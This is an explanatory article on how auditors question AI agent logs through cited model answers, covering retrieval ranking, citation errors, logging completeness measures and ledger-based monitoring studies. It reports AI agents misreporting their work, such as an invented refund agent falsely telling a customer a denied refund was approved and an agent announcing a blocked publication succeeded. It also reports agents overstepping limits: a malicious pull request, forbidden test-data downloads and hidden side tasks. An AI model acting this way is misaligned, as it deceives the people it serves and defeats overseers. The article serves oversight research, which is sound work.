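# Asking questions of an AI agent's logs: cited answers, unsupported answers and how auditors check them

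## How a cited answer about an agent's log is produced, and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools (such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's payment system), reads the results and decides what to do next. While it works, the software around it writes a log. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, count as log material all the model's inputs and outputs, everything its tools return, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Each log entry is a record, and all the records of one run, in order, make up a transcript.

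An evaluator with a strange test score, a company's auditor or an investigator after an incident may want to know what an AI agent did. If the transcript is long, they can give the question to another language model, which searches or reads the log and writes an answer with footnotes to individual records. The agent whose behaviour is in question is the audited agent, and the model that writes the answer is the answering model. Each footnote is a citation, and it supports a claim if the record, read in its context, shows the claim to be true of the log.

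People hand over questions about an agent's logs because they cannot read all the logs themselves. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reviewed 6,390 transcripts from one of its own test series, in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, and most held between 100 and 800 messages. If every transcript were exactly 10,000 words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours, well over two working years, to read them all once.

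The scores alone would have misled the UK AI Security Institute. About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's own messages in them were variants of a refusal, most of them typed into the tool for submitting solutions. A low score for that model is weak evidence of how well it can hack. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the Institute's summary of the same work, adds that two agents with the same success rate may differ in how often they misreport their progress or leave out important information, which matters more for audits.

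The team read a sample of the transcripts by hand, ran keyword searches, and had GPT-4.1 check a subset for a given statement, one message at a time. Checking 90 transcripts of failed attempts cost about £30 per statement. The whole collection is 71 times as large, so checking all of it for one statement would cost about £2,100, and probably less, since failed attempts tend to be longer. A written answer with citations is more demanding than these yes-or-no checks and can go wrong in more ways.

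Runs can also be far longer than the ones in that study. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a single run in which an agent set out to write a machine-learning paper and generated almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The agent deployed sub-agents 79 times, and their work accounts for 89% of the total. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that using a model to analyse such logs creates more text to check, and that auditors may end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

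Sometimes questions about an agent's log are urgent. In a 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent opened a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) on a real public GitHub project. The team stopped everything within an hour of the alert. It then spent hours and days reviewing all 122 runs, with automated scanning and expert reading in parallel, to find out what had happened and whether anything similar had occurred elsewhere.

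### A refund in eight records

A small invented log makes the mechanics easier to follow. A shop's customer-service agent handles a refund, and the software writes eight records.

| Record | Kind | Text |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | policy given to the agent | Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval. |
| R2 | customer's message | I want a refund of $240. |
| R3 | tool result | Order lookup: total $240. |
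| R4 | agent's message | I will ask a supervisor. |
| R5 | tool result | Approval request: queued. |
| R6 | tool result | Refund call: success. |
| R7 | agent's message to the customer | Your refund was supervisor-approved and has been paid. |
| R8 | tool result | Approval request: denied. |

The auditor asks, "Was the refund approved before it was paid?" The table shows that it was not. The refund call succeeded (R6) while the approval request was still in the queue (R5), and the request was later denied (R8). The agent's statement to the customer in R7 is false.

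### Finding the records

The usual way to answer questions about a log of realistic size is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of text for passages that match the question and gives them to a model to answer from. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Software first cuts the text into pieces and indexes them. When a question arrives, the search ranks the pieces by how well they match it and keeps the best k, a number chosen in advance. The model then receives the question and those k pieces.

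A log is easier to split than a book because it already comes in records, but splitting it still loses context. For example, R8 alone does not show which refund it concerns, or that the money had gone out by then.

The older way to rank is by keyword. A common formula, BM25, gives a record r a score for a question q by adding up a contribution from every word t in the question:

$$\text{score}(q,r)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,r}}{f_{t,r}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|r|}{L}\right)}$$

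N is the number of records, and nₜ is the number of records that contain the word. Rare words count for more. The fraction on the right grows with f, the number of times the word occurs in the record, and shrinks as the record's length |r| grows relative to the average length L. The constants k₁ (not the k above) and b are usually set to 1.2 and 0.75. Before counting, the index strips word endings, so "approval" and "approved" become the same word, and drops filler words such as "was" and "the".

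For the refund question, that leaves four words: "refund", "approve", "before" and "paid". R7 scores 1.12 because it contains three of them, including "paid", which no other record has. The policy in R1 contains two and scores 0.53. R5, R6 and R8 each contain one and have the same length, so they tie at 0.35. R2 scores 0.32, and R3 and R4 score 0.

If k is 3, the model gets R7, R1 and one of three tied records. If ties go to the earlier record, the third is R5, "queued". The denial is included only when k reaches 5. That is five of the eight records, and no auditor could retrieve that proportion of a real log. A shop's full log would also have thousands of other records about refunds and approvals that could take the same places.

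The ranking depends heavily on how the auditor words the question. R8 ranks first when the question is "Was the approval request denied?" An auditor who asks the neutral question may therefore miss a denial that an auditor who already suspected it would find.

Keyword search also misses whatever the log expresses in other words. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", found a few, and then saw on reading that some transcripts contained clear refusals with none of those words in them. Embeddings are meant to close that gap. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, such that texts with related content get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

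$$\cos(q,r)=\frac{q_1r_1+q_2r_2+\dots+q_Dr_D}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by their lengths as vectors, so only direction affects the score. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

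According to *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025), embeddings can match passages by meaning even when no words overlap, while keyword search is efficient and gives results a person can interpret. In *SAGE* (2026), the keyword search method BM25 consistently beat the embedding models on long documents with scattered evidence. Embedding models had done better on an earlier benchmark, where the answer was usually near the start of a document. Some systems, such as *SPARC-RAG* (2026), keep both kinds of index for the same passages.

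### Why the agent's own account ranks high

Published experiments give only limited reason to expect that an embedding would help retrieve R8, even though a denial is plainly relevant to a question about approval. None of the experiments used agent logs, so applying their results to the refund is an inference.

Embeddings are known to register opposites poorly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 to the original and the negation 0.94. This example is worse than most, since across all the near-paraphrases in Cao's data, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in about 77% of cases. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reports a similarity of 0.9608 between an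 instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold". However, Frias's collections are small and had one annotator, and the best embedding models he tested separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well once the amount of shared wording was equal.

This weakness alone does not push R8 down the list. If "approved" and "denied" sit close together, a question about approval should bring up denials too. But the score measures whether a record is about the approval and is a poor guide to whether the record settles the matter. R7 discusses the approval in almost the auditor's own words.

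That kind of match strongly affects how a search ranks records. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested embedding-based search on pairs of passages about the same thing. One question asked who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One passage repeats the title and mentions mixed reviews, while the other names the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated sentences. Across 250 such pairs, the eight models tested ranked the passage with the answer first between 0.4% and 8.0% of the time. The researchers built the pairs to combine several biases (toward short texts, repeated names and exact wording), so the figures show worst-case rather than everyday performance. But an agent's log can contain such pairs without anyone designing them. R7 is a short sentence in the question's vocabulary. In a real system, R8 would be one status field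 in a block of identifiers and timestamps.

Fayyaz and colleagues then added a false answer to the decoy passage. The search ranked this version above the real evidence every time, and two OpenAI models that received it answered worse than they did with no passage. R7 is the same sort of decoy, a fluent sentence on exactly the right topic that gives the wrong answer. The audited agent wrote it into the log.

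The search model may also favour text containing the answer that its stored knowledge favours. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrieval models on pairs of template sentences about encyclopaedic facts. The more strongly a model's stored knowledge favoured one answer, the higher the model tended to score the sentence naming that answer, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The effect was weaker (0.13 to 0.30) but still present when that sentence expressed a different relation from the one in the question. A model trained on many examples of approved refunds might favour "approved" in the same way, but the paper did not test anything like that.

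### Writing the answer and attaching the footnotes

Suppose the search returned R7, R1 and R5. Software pastes them into a prompt with their labels, the question and an instruction to cite a record for every claim. A plausible reply is: "Yes. Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval [R1], and a supervisor approved this one [R7]." A more careful model might flag the word "queued" in R5 as a reason for doubt, but it could not report the denial, because the prompt did not include the record of it.

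Kim and colleagues write that, in retrieval generally, a model cannot make up for what the search misses. They allow an exception for questions of common knowledge, which a model may answer from its training. That exception does not apply to an agent's log, because a model cannot learn from its training what a supervisor decided about a particular refund.

The labels can also be wrong. In the simplest design, the model generates "[R7]" as it generates every other word, by predicting what comes next. The label may therefore be unrelated to the reason for the claim, and the record may not even exist. Software can look up the label afterwards and turn it into a link. Asking for citations still seems to help. Dubois and colleagues note that when models read transcripts, their output sometimes describes content that is clearly not there, and that requiring them to cite the relevant passage makes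 this less common. This is practical advice, and they give no figure for the reduction.

Automatic quality scores may not detect the wrong answer either. Kim and colleagues describe a common one called faithfulness, the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support. The reply above makes two statements. If the judge accepts R7 as true, both are supported and the score is 1.0, the maximum. The measure compares the answer only with the retrieved passages, which did not include R8.

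### Reading the whole transcript instead

The alternative is to skip the search and give the answering model the whole log. With eight records this is clearly better, because no ranking can drop R8. It is harder with longer logs because a model's input has a maximum length, and Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for reading such logs, says that a single agent transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. Models also read long inputs less reliably than short ones. The UK AI Security Institute first gave its scanning model entire transcripts and got more dependable results when it switched to single messages. Dubois and colleagues also recommend splitting long transcripts.

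For the refund, though, reading record by record would miss the breach, which lies in the order of R5, R6 and R8. Each record is harmless on its own: a "queued" status, a successful refund call, and a denial if nobody has paid. A scanner that looked only at R7, and was asked whether the message states that a supervisor approved the refund, would correctly answer yes. Dubois and colleagues note that some signals, such as inconsistency across a conversation, need the full context.

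An analysis agent, which is an answering model that plans its own searches, falls between the two. After reading "queued" in R5, it could search for every later result of the approval tool, which would return R8. Whether it does so depends on whether it treats the question as still open after reading R7.

### The kinds of error

Different answering models could get these eight records wrong in different ways, and an auditor needs a different check for each.

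A model might write that "a supervisor approved the refund at 14:02 [R9]" when the log has no R9. This is fabricated evidence, meaning a record, quotation or event that does not exist in the log. A fabricated quotation can also cite a real record, for instance if the model quotes R8 as "Approval request: approved" when R8 does not contain those words. Fabricated records and quotations are the easiest errors to catch, because a simple program can look up the label and compare the quoted words with the record.

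Misattribution, where the cited record exists but does not support the claim, is harder to detect. In "a supervisor approved the refund [R5]", for example, R5 reads "queued". Misattribution also includes crediting an act to the wrong actor or step, as in "the supervisor told the customer about the approval [R7]" when the agent did. A milder case is "the agent requested approval [R4]". The agent did request it, but R4 records only its intention to do so, and the request itself is in R5. A similar problem appears in larger systems. Transect labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, which Pilditch and colleagues warn may differ from what the sub-agents did.

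An answer can also cite the right record and still be unsupported, because the model has treated a self-report, the audited agent's own statement about an event, as proof that the event happened. Suppose the answer is "a supervisor approved the refund [R7]", and R7 is a message in which the agent tells the customer so. R7 supports only the claim that "the agent told the customer that a supervisor had approved the refund". An auditor who checks the citation quickly may accept either version, because the record does mention a supervisor's approval. This may be the most serious of the errors for an audit, since auditors are often trying to find out whether the agent's statements are true.

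An answer can also mislead by omission, even when every citation is correct. "The agent requested approval [R5] and the refund then went through [R6]" is accurate but leaves out R8, which would change the answer. Without R8, a reader might infer that the supervisor was slow to respond and the agent did not wait. Checking the citations will not reveal the omission, because the answer does not cite R8. The search may have failed to return R8, or the model may have received it and not used it. A list of the records the search returned would show which happened, but the finished answer does not.

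The last kind is a claim of absence, such as "the log contains no denial". A model that has seen only three of eight records cannot support this claim, whatever those three contain. Kim and colleagues give an example with 100 pieces of text in which every test question retrieves the same three. The answers can score perfectly even though the tests cover only 3% of the collection. To establish that something is not in a log, somebody has to check every place it could be, either by reading everything or by using an exact filter whose coverage is known, such as one that returns all results of the approval tool.

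Correct negative answers need this too. "No approval came before the payment" is correct, but R5 and R6 alone do not prove it, since an approval could have arrived between them. If the agent made only one request, R8 makes the case much stronger, because a request denied after the payment had presumably not been granted before it. A small k drops R8, so the model cannot cite it as positive evidence for its "no".

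### What the log records and what happened

All of these checks compare an answer with the log, so a perfect result means only that the answer matches the log. R6 shows that the refund tool returned "success", but confirming that $240 reached the customer's account would require the bank's records. R8 shows that the approval tool returned "denied", but a supervisor might have given approval earlier in an unrecorded phone call. The log itself may also lack detail, if nobody recorded the tool results or if a system condensed them into summaries before the auditor saw them.

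An answer can be worded to stay within what the records support, as in "The refund call succeeded while the approval request was queued, and the request later came back denied [R5, R6, R8]." The statement "The agent paid the customer without permission" is probably true but goes beyond the records, so an auditor who wants to rely on it should ask the supervisor.

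## Auditable Agents: what a log must hold before it can be cited

The eight refund records show which tools the agent used and what they returned, but not what the agent sent. R6 reads "Refund call: success", with no order number or amount. A reader can safely infer both from context when the log covers one customer and one refund, but would be guessing with a shop's full log.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures for gaps of this kind. The Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions about which the log holds anything at all. Record Fidelity (RF) is the share of the necessary fields that survive, averaged over the actions the log does cover:

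$$\text{ACR}=\frac{|C|}{|A|}\qquad\qquad \text{RF}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{a\in C}\frac{|F_a\cap L_a|}{|F_a|}$$

A is the set of relevant actions that took place, such as tool calls, database queries, file operations and approvals. C is the subset of A with at least one field in the log. For each action a in A, Fₐ is the smallest set of fields from which an auditor could reconstruct what a did, and Lₐ is the set of fields the log holds about a.

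Someone has to choose which fields to count for each action. Nian and colleagues describe every step by its type, input, output, time and context, and the first four are enough for the refund example. The relevant actions are the order lookup (R3), the approval request (R5), the refund call (R6) and the supervisor's decision (R8). If the inputs are removed, all four actions still appear in the log, so ACR is 4/4 = 1, but each keeps only three of its four fields, so RF is 0.75. If the software had kept every input but never written R8, ACR would be 0.75 and RF would be 1.

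An RF of 0.75 makes this log look better than it is, because the average gives every field the same weight and the missing field matters most. The rule in R1 requires approval for refunds above $200. R3 gives the order total but not the refund amount, and the agent might have refunded only $40 for a damaged item, which needs no approval. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a log: comply, violate and undecidable. The result is undecidable if a field that the rule needs is missing from every record that could supply it.

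### Correct citations to thin records

Suppose the agent also handled a $900 refund that afternoon, and the log holds no inputs for either refund. The answering model writes, "The $240 refund went through while its approval request was queued, and the request later came back denied [R5, R6, R8]." All three records exist and contain the words "queued", "success" and "denied", so an auditor who looks up the citations will probably pass them. But nothing in R8 ties the denial to the $240 refund, and the supervisor may have been refusing the $900 one. The model can support only the claim that a refund call succeeded and some approval request was later denied.

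*GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of real logs from agents that run inside GitHub workflows, includes cases where the log holds the path and size of the agent's instruction file but not its text. An answer can cite that record to show that the agent had instructions, but not to show what they were. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, sensibly credits a logging method with recording inputs and results only if it keeps the content itself, not just identifiers, timestamps and status.

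Permissions are a separate field, which logs written for debugging often lack. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient.

The same paper warns that rich logs can expose credentials and private records to developers and auditors who do not need them, which is a good reason to keep less. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing a hash of each input and output, a short fingerprint computed from the text, instead of the text, and claims this would preserve auditability. That seems only partly true when a language model answers questions from the log. An auditor who already suspects that the agent paid $240 can hash the suspected input and compare it with the stored hash, but a model reading the log cannot recover the amount from the hash and has no text to quote.

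Missing stages of a run cause a similar problem. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, changes the text after a policy blocks it, and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final send, an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent got around the policy. They measure the share of a run's phases that the log covers, but this measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, which they leave as an open problem.

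ACR has the same limitation. Its denominator is the number of actions that took place, so an auditor can't compute ACR from the log alone. The auditor also needs a second source, such as the payment provider's list of refunds, or a test run in which the actions are known in advance.

### How existing systems measure up

Nian and colleagues report no ACR or RF for any real system. They check eleven earlier works against five requirements for an audit: a record of what happened, its context, whether it followed policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. None of the eleven meets all five. Only two of the approaches they survey protect records against undetected changes, for instance by chaining them. Each record in a chain carries a hash of the one before it, so changing any record breaks the links that follow. Protection added later, such as a signature, cannot show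 that nobody edited the log before then.

Auditable Agents gives only indirect evidence from real code. The team's own scanner raised 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper argues that a system with such holes is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the scan did not measure the records themselves. The count may also include many false positives. A later version of the scanner raised 680 findings in another project, OpenClaw, and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives.

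The evidence on how much logging slows an agent is more direct, though it too comes from the team's own software. Their Aegis system intercepts each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, chained record with the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. A delay this small is a poor reason to leave out the arguments. Aegis still gives an incomplete record of responsibility, because it identifies the component that made the call but not everyone upstream who delegated the work.

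### GitLab's author field

The software-development platform GitLab sells AI agents and offers an audit report of what they did. *Audit AI events*, the manual page for this beta feature, explains that by default an agent session runs under a combined identity and each event lists a service account (an account that belongs to software) as its author. The person who started the session appears in the event's details, in fields such as `human_author_name`.

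An auditor might ask, "Who started the session that changed the deployment settings?" A model that reads the author field will name the service account and cite a real event with that name in the field. The answer is wrong, but checking the quoted words would not reveal the error. If the session instead used a person's own access token, that person is the event's author and the `human_author` fields are absent. An answer that "Maria deleted the branch" could then describe something an agent did with Maria's token. To read the log correctly, a model needs the rules for both cases, which are in the manual but missing from the events.

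GitLab also doesn't store these events until an administrator enables storage. On installations that run their own AI gateway, the dashboard receives no events unless somebody configures the gateway to forward them. An empty report may therefore mean that no agent ran or that nobody turned on recording. Some agent workflows keep only metadata such as status, timing, model and tool names, with no prompts, responses or tool content. Such a log could reach an ACR of 1 with an RF of about 0.5 when scored on the four fields used for the refund.

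### Evidence the agent cannot write

Adding fields to a log does not help if the audited agent supplies the important ones. In one *GH-AWTrace* example, an agent tried to publish a summary, a permission rule blocked the command, and the agent announced a different approach. It then wrote, "Perfect! The triage summary has been successfully published." Citing that sentence as proof of publication would repeat the mistake with R7. The proof would be a tool result or the published summary itself.

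HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and passes messages between agents, on 210 tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. It is designed to take evidence only from channels that the agents cannot manipulate or anticipate. The framework records messages between agents and each tool call, with its arguments and result, in an append-only file. For most tasks the tools work on a small database, and the framework keeps a copy of the database's final state. The access rules and scoring criteria stay hidden until the run is over.

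In the refund example, the final database would show whether the shop's system had recorded a payment and for how much, whatever the agent told the customer. One of HarnessAudit's checks also requires the log to include the arguments of tool calls, which it compares with a list of permitted values. This catches an agent that uses the right tool on the wrong customer's record.

In practice, the separation is less complete. HarnessAudit reads the tool calls of three widely used harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, from session files that the harnesses themselves write. Those files are better evidence than an agent's closing message, but they are independent of the agent only if it cannot edit them. Liu and colleagues describe isolating the files for Codex but do not report an agent trying to tamper with them. The database copy is stronger evidence because it shows the result of the calls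 without relying on the session file. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a related precaution in a research tool called TRACE, which saves everything the model receives before each call and does not expose the logger to the agent.

### Binding each claim to its evidence

HarnessAudit improves the records but does not connect them to the sentences in an answer. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for that connection. It is designed for research agents, which may write that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points when the gain in the experiment log is smaller. The format stores the claim as a record with its own identifier. A binding links the claim to the evidence and gives the exact place and the value found there. A separate record holds the verdict of a checker, which may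 be a program, a model or a person.

For a false sentence about the refund, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim C1 | "A supervisor approved the refund." |
| Binding | C1 → R8, status field, value "denied" |
| Verdict | C1 contradicted; name and version of the checker; time |

The binding contains a record identifier such as "[R8]", as an ordinary footnote would, but it also tells the auditor which field to read and what value to expect there. A later checker that disagrees adds its verdict beside the old one without replacing it. If someone withholds a record's content for privacy, the format keeps a trace of the record so that an auditor can tell withheld evidence from missing evidence.

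Yin and colleagues propose this format but report no test of it. They suggest testing whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with such records than without them. The format would not prevent self-reports from being accepted as proof, since a careless checker could still return "supported" if the answering model bound C1 to R7. It also would not reveal omissions. HarnessAudit's separate channels help with the self-reports but not with the omissions.

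### What DiscoveryAgent's auditors found

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence on whether better-organised records lead to better audits. The DiscoveryAgent research system saves a checkpoint of every query, report and version of its code. Separate audit agents can then search the checkpoints, answer a scientist's questions and rerun analyses.

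The team took 50 claims from the final report of a DiscoveryAgent run on classifying stars, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the altered ones. It repeated this with five different selections of claims. The audits were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were really altered with the share of altered claims that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the auditor's model, the mean F1 was 0.965 when the auditor had the research records and 0.268 when it had the report but no records. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. With a mean as low as 0.268, the auditor must have missed most of the alterations.

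Auditors also did worse on the records of two other systems, because the evidence they needed was hard to find. In one case, a report had inflated a data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the obvious summary pointed to another file for the true value. In another, a report had dropped a warning that the researchers' agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was in the records, scattered across separate experiments. ACR and RF would not reflect this difficulty, since both measure whether information survives, not how hard it is to find.

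Queen and colleagues then gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper generated from another run. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, against 0.25 in the first. The gap is large, but the groups were tiny, and the difference could have come from the agent, the checkpoints or both. The team was also testing its own system. The second group reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 could be genuine faults or false alarms.

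The most convincing result was unplanned. An audit agent traced some suspicious cached predictions to a download of test data that DiscoveryAgent had been told to avoid, and identified the round of the download. The team went back to the checkpoint before that round, tightened the restrictions and reran the research.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging in systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside that class. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 places the same duty on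 deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

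Article 12 mostly describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, and does not specify which fields they must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a provider might argue that tool names and timestamps are enough, and an auditor could then receive a lawful log that does not show what the agent sent to its tools.

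## Memory and ledgers built from logs: what is lost or invented before the question is asked

Many systems first condense an agent's log into a shorter, searchable memory store, and the model answers questions from that store. The model may never read the log itself, so it can't use details missing from the store, even if the log recorded them.

Condensing logs is useful because a model otherwise has to reread the whole transcript, which may be 30,000 tokens long, for every question. Some transcripts don't fit into a model's input at all. Auditors also tend to ask many questions about the same logs, including ones nobody had thought of when the agent ran, such as whether any agent last spring broke a rule the company wrote this autumn.

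A model can condense a log by writing a summary of the run. It can also extract individual facts and store each as an entry, merging or overwriting entries as later records come in. An event ledger lists the agent's actions in order with their recipients, amounts and results. Token-level compression deletes the words that a small model rates as least necessary and leaves the rest unchanged. All four methods select what to keep before anyone has asked the question.

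### The refund in three facts

A fact extractor might reduce the eight refund records to this:

| Fact | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval. | R1 |
| F2 | The customer asked for a refund of $240. | R2 |
| F3 | The refund was supervisor-approved and paid. | R7 |

When the auditor asks whether the refund was approved before it was paid, the answering model writes, "Yes, a supervisor approved it [F3]." The auditor follows F3 to R7 and finds a real record with almost the same words. The citation resolves, but the denial in R8 is missing from the store, so the model can't find it even by reading every fact there. A search of the raw records would have returned R8 once k reached 5.

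F3 also no longer shows that R7 was a message from the agent to the customer. A careful reader of the log would treat R7 as a self-report, but the store presents its content as fact.

An extractor that tracked the approval request could fail differently. It would store "queued" from R5 and should update that to "denied" when R8 arrives. If it misses the update, the store keeps showing a pending request. If it overwrites the old value, the store shows a denied request and a paid refund but no longer shows that the refund was paid before the denial.

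### Write Once, Check Many

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, is the most detailed test of condensed agent logs. A writer model read each transcript once and produced a ledger of what the agent did. The writer was not shown the rules that the ledger would be used to check, and it was told to leave out judgments. A reader model later received the ledger and one rule, without the transcript, and returned a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

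The study used two forms of ledger. The structured form has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions and a count of operations. The narrative form is a chronological prose account with a target of about 1,100 tokens. The same model, Gemma-4-12B, wrote and read both. It has 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The transcripts came from three benchmarks, 300 from each. SHADE-Arena gives agents office-style tasks. In half of its transcripts the agent also completed a hidden side task that it should not have done, and the other half were benign. The median SHADE-Arena transcript was 27,800 tokens long. The τ-bench transcripts, from airline and retail customer service, and the τ²-bench transcripts, from telecom support, were much shorter, with medians of 3,600 and 3,700 tokens. Nagarajan and colleagues dropped SHADE-Arena transcripts longer than about 65,000 tokens,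 11% of the collection, so the experiment does not cover the longest logs, where condensing would be most useful.

The rules were of three main kinds. Some forbade a single action, such as deleting a file. Others forbade the same actions in plain words, without tool names. The third kind, combined rules, depended on several facts at once, such as a ban on emailing anyone whose address the user never mentioned. A script computed the correct verdicts from the tool results. An auditor with a complete log could therefore check most of these rules with a short program, so the experiment mainly tests whether a ledger preserves facts recorded explicitly in the log.

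The measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen transcript that breaks the rule gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one that does not, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|V|\,|N|}\sum_{v\in V}\sum_{n\in N}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_v>s_n]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_v=s_n]\right)$$

AUC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one transcript that breaks the rule and one that complies, in which the violation has the higher suspicion score, with a tie counted as half. If two violations score 8 and 3, and two compliant transcripts score 3 and 1, the violation scores higher in three of the four pairs and ties in one, so AUC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5. Nagarajan and colleagues computed AUC for each rule and then averaged over the rules in a set.

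They compared the ledgers with having the same 12B model, or a larger 31B one, reread the whole transcript for every rule. In another baseline, a script listed each tool call with its addresses, amounts and other identifiers, and the 12B model read that list.

| Rules | Narrative ledger, 12B | Rereading, 12B | Rereading, 31B | Script, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | .882 | .881 | .923 | .802 |
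| SHADE-Arena, plain words | .891 | .836 | .898 | .800 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined | .777 | .706 | .713 | .624 |
| τ-bench, single action | .938 | .830 | .929 | .963 |
| τ-bench, plain words | .920 | .769 | .829 | .932 |
| τ-bench, combined | .825 | .823 | .905 | .496 |
| τ²-bench, single action | .979 | .971 | .992 | .994 |
| τ²-bench, plain words | .966 | .816 | .969 | .980 |

With the same 12B reader, the ledger did significantly better than rereading the transcripts on four of the eight sets, and the other four did not differ significantly. So condensing a log doesn't have to make answers worse. But most of the gain on SHADE-Arena's combined rules came from one rule, the ban on emailing people the user had not mentioned. The 31B model, rereading the transcripts, scored higher than the ledger on five sets, though some of those gaps are tiny.

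The ledger seems to help mainly because a small model has trouble finding the relevant actions in a long text. When the 12B model had to list the relevant actions before giving its verdict on the full transcript, its disadvantage largely disappeared. Adding the full action log after the ledger lowered AUC by 0.086 on SHADE-Arena's combined rules and by 0.131 on τ-bench's plain-word rules. A stronger model would probably gain less from a ledger.

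Nagarajan and colleagues note that the τ-bench text they gave to the writers and the rereading models omitted the tool calls from the GPT-4o transcripts, which make up half of the set. The comparison between the ledger and rereading is still fair because both used the same text. The script's high τ-bench scores are not comparable with the others because it read the original calls directly. On the GPT-4o half, the ledger's lead is in interpreting logs with missing actions.

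AUC also somewhat overstates how well all of these methods would work in practice, because an auditor has to choose a score above which to investigate. With thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of compliant transcripts, the narrative ledger caught 60% of the violations of SHADE-Arena's combined rules. The 31B model caught 45% and the 12B model 6%.

### What it costs

Writing the ledger for a SHADE-Arena transcript took about 31,900 tokens. Each later check took about 2,100, against about 30,050 for rereading. The ledger is cheaper once the number of checks k satisfies

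$$k>\frac{31{,}900}{30{,}050-2{,}100}\approx 1.14$$

and so from the second check onwards. Eight checks took 48,800 tokens with the ledger and 240,400 with rereading. On the shorter τ-bench transcripts, seven checks took 13,700 against 29,700.

These savings depend on asking the questions one at a time. When Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules into one prompt on another set of transcripts, from a synthetic calendar task, rereading took 51,000 tokens per transcript and the structured ledger took 48,000, with almost the same AUC. An auditor who already has all the questions therefore has little reason to build a ledger first.

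### What the ledgers left out

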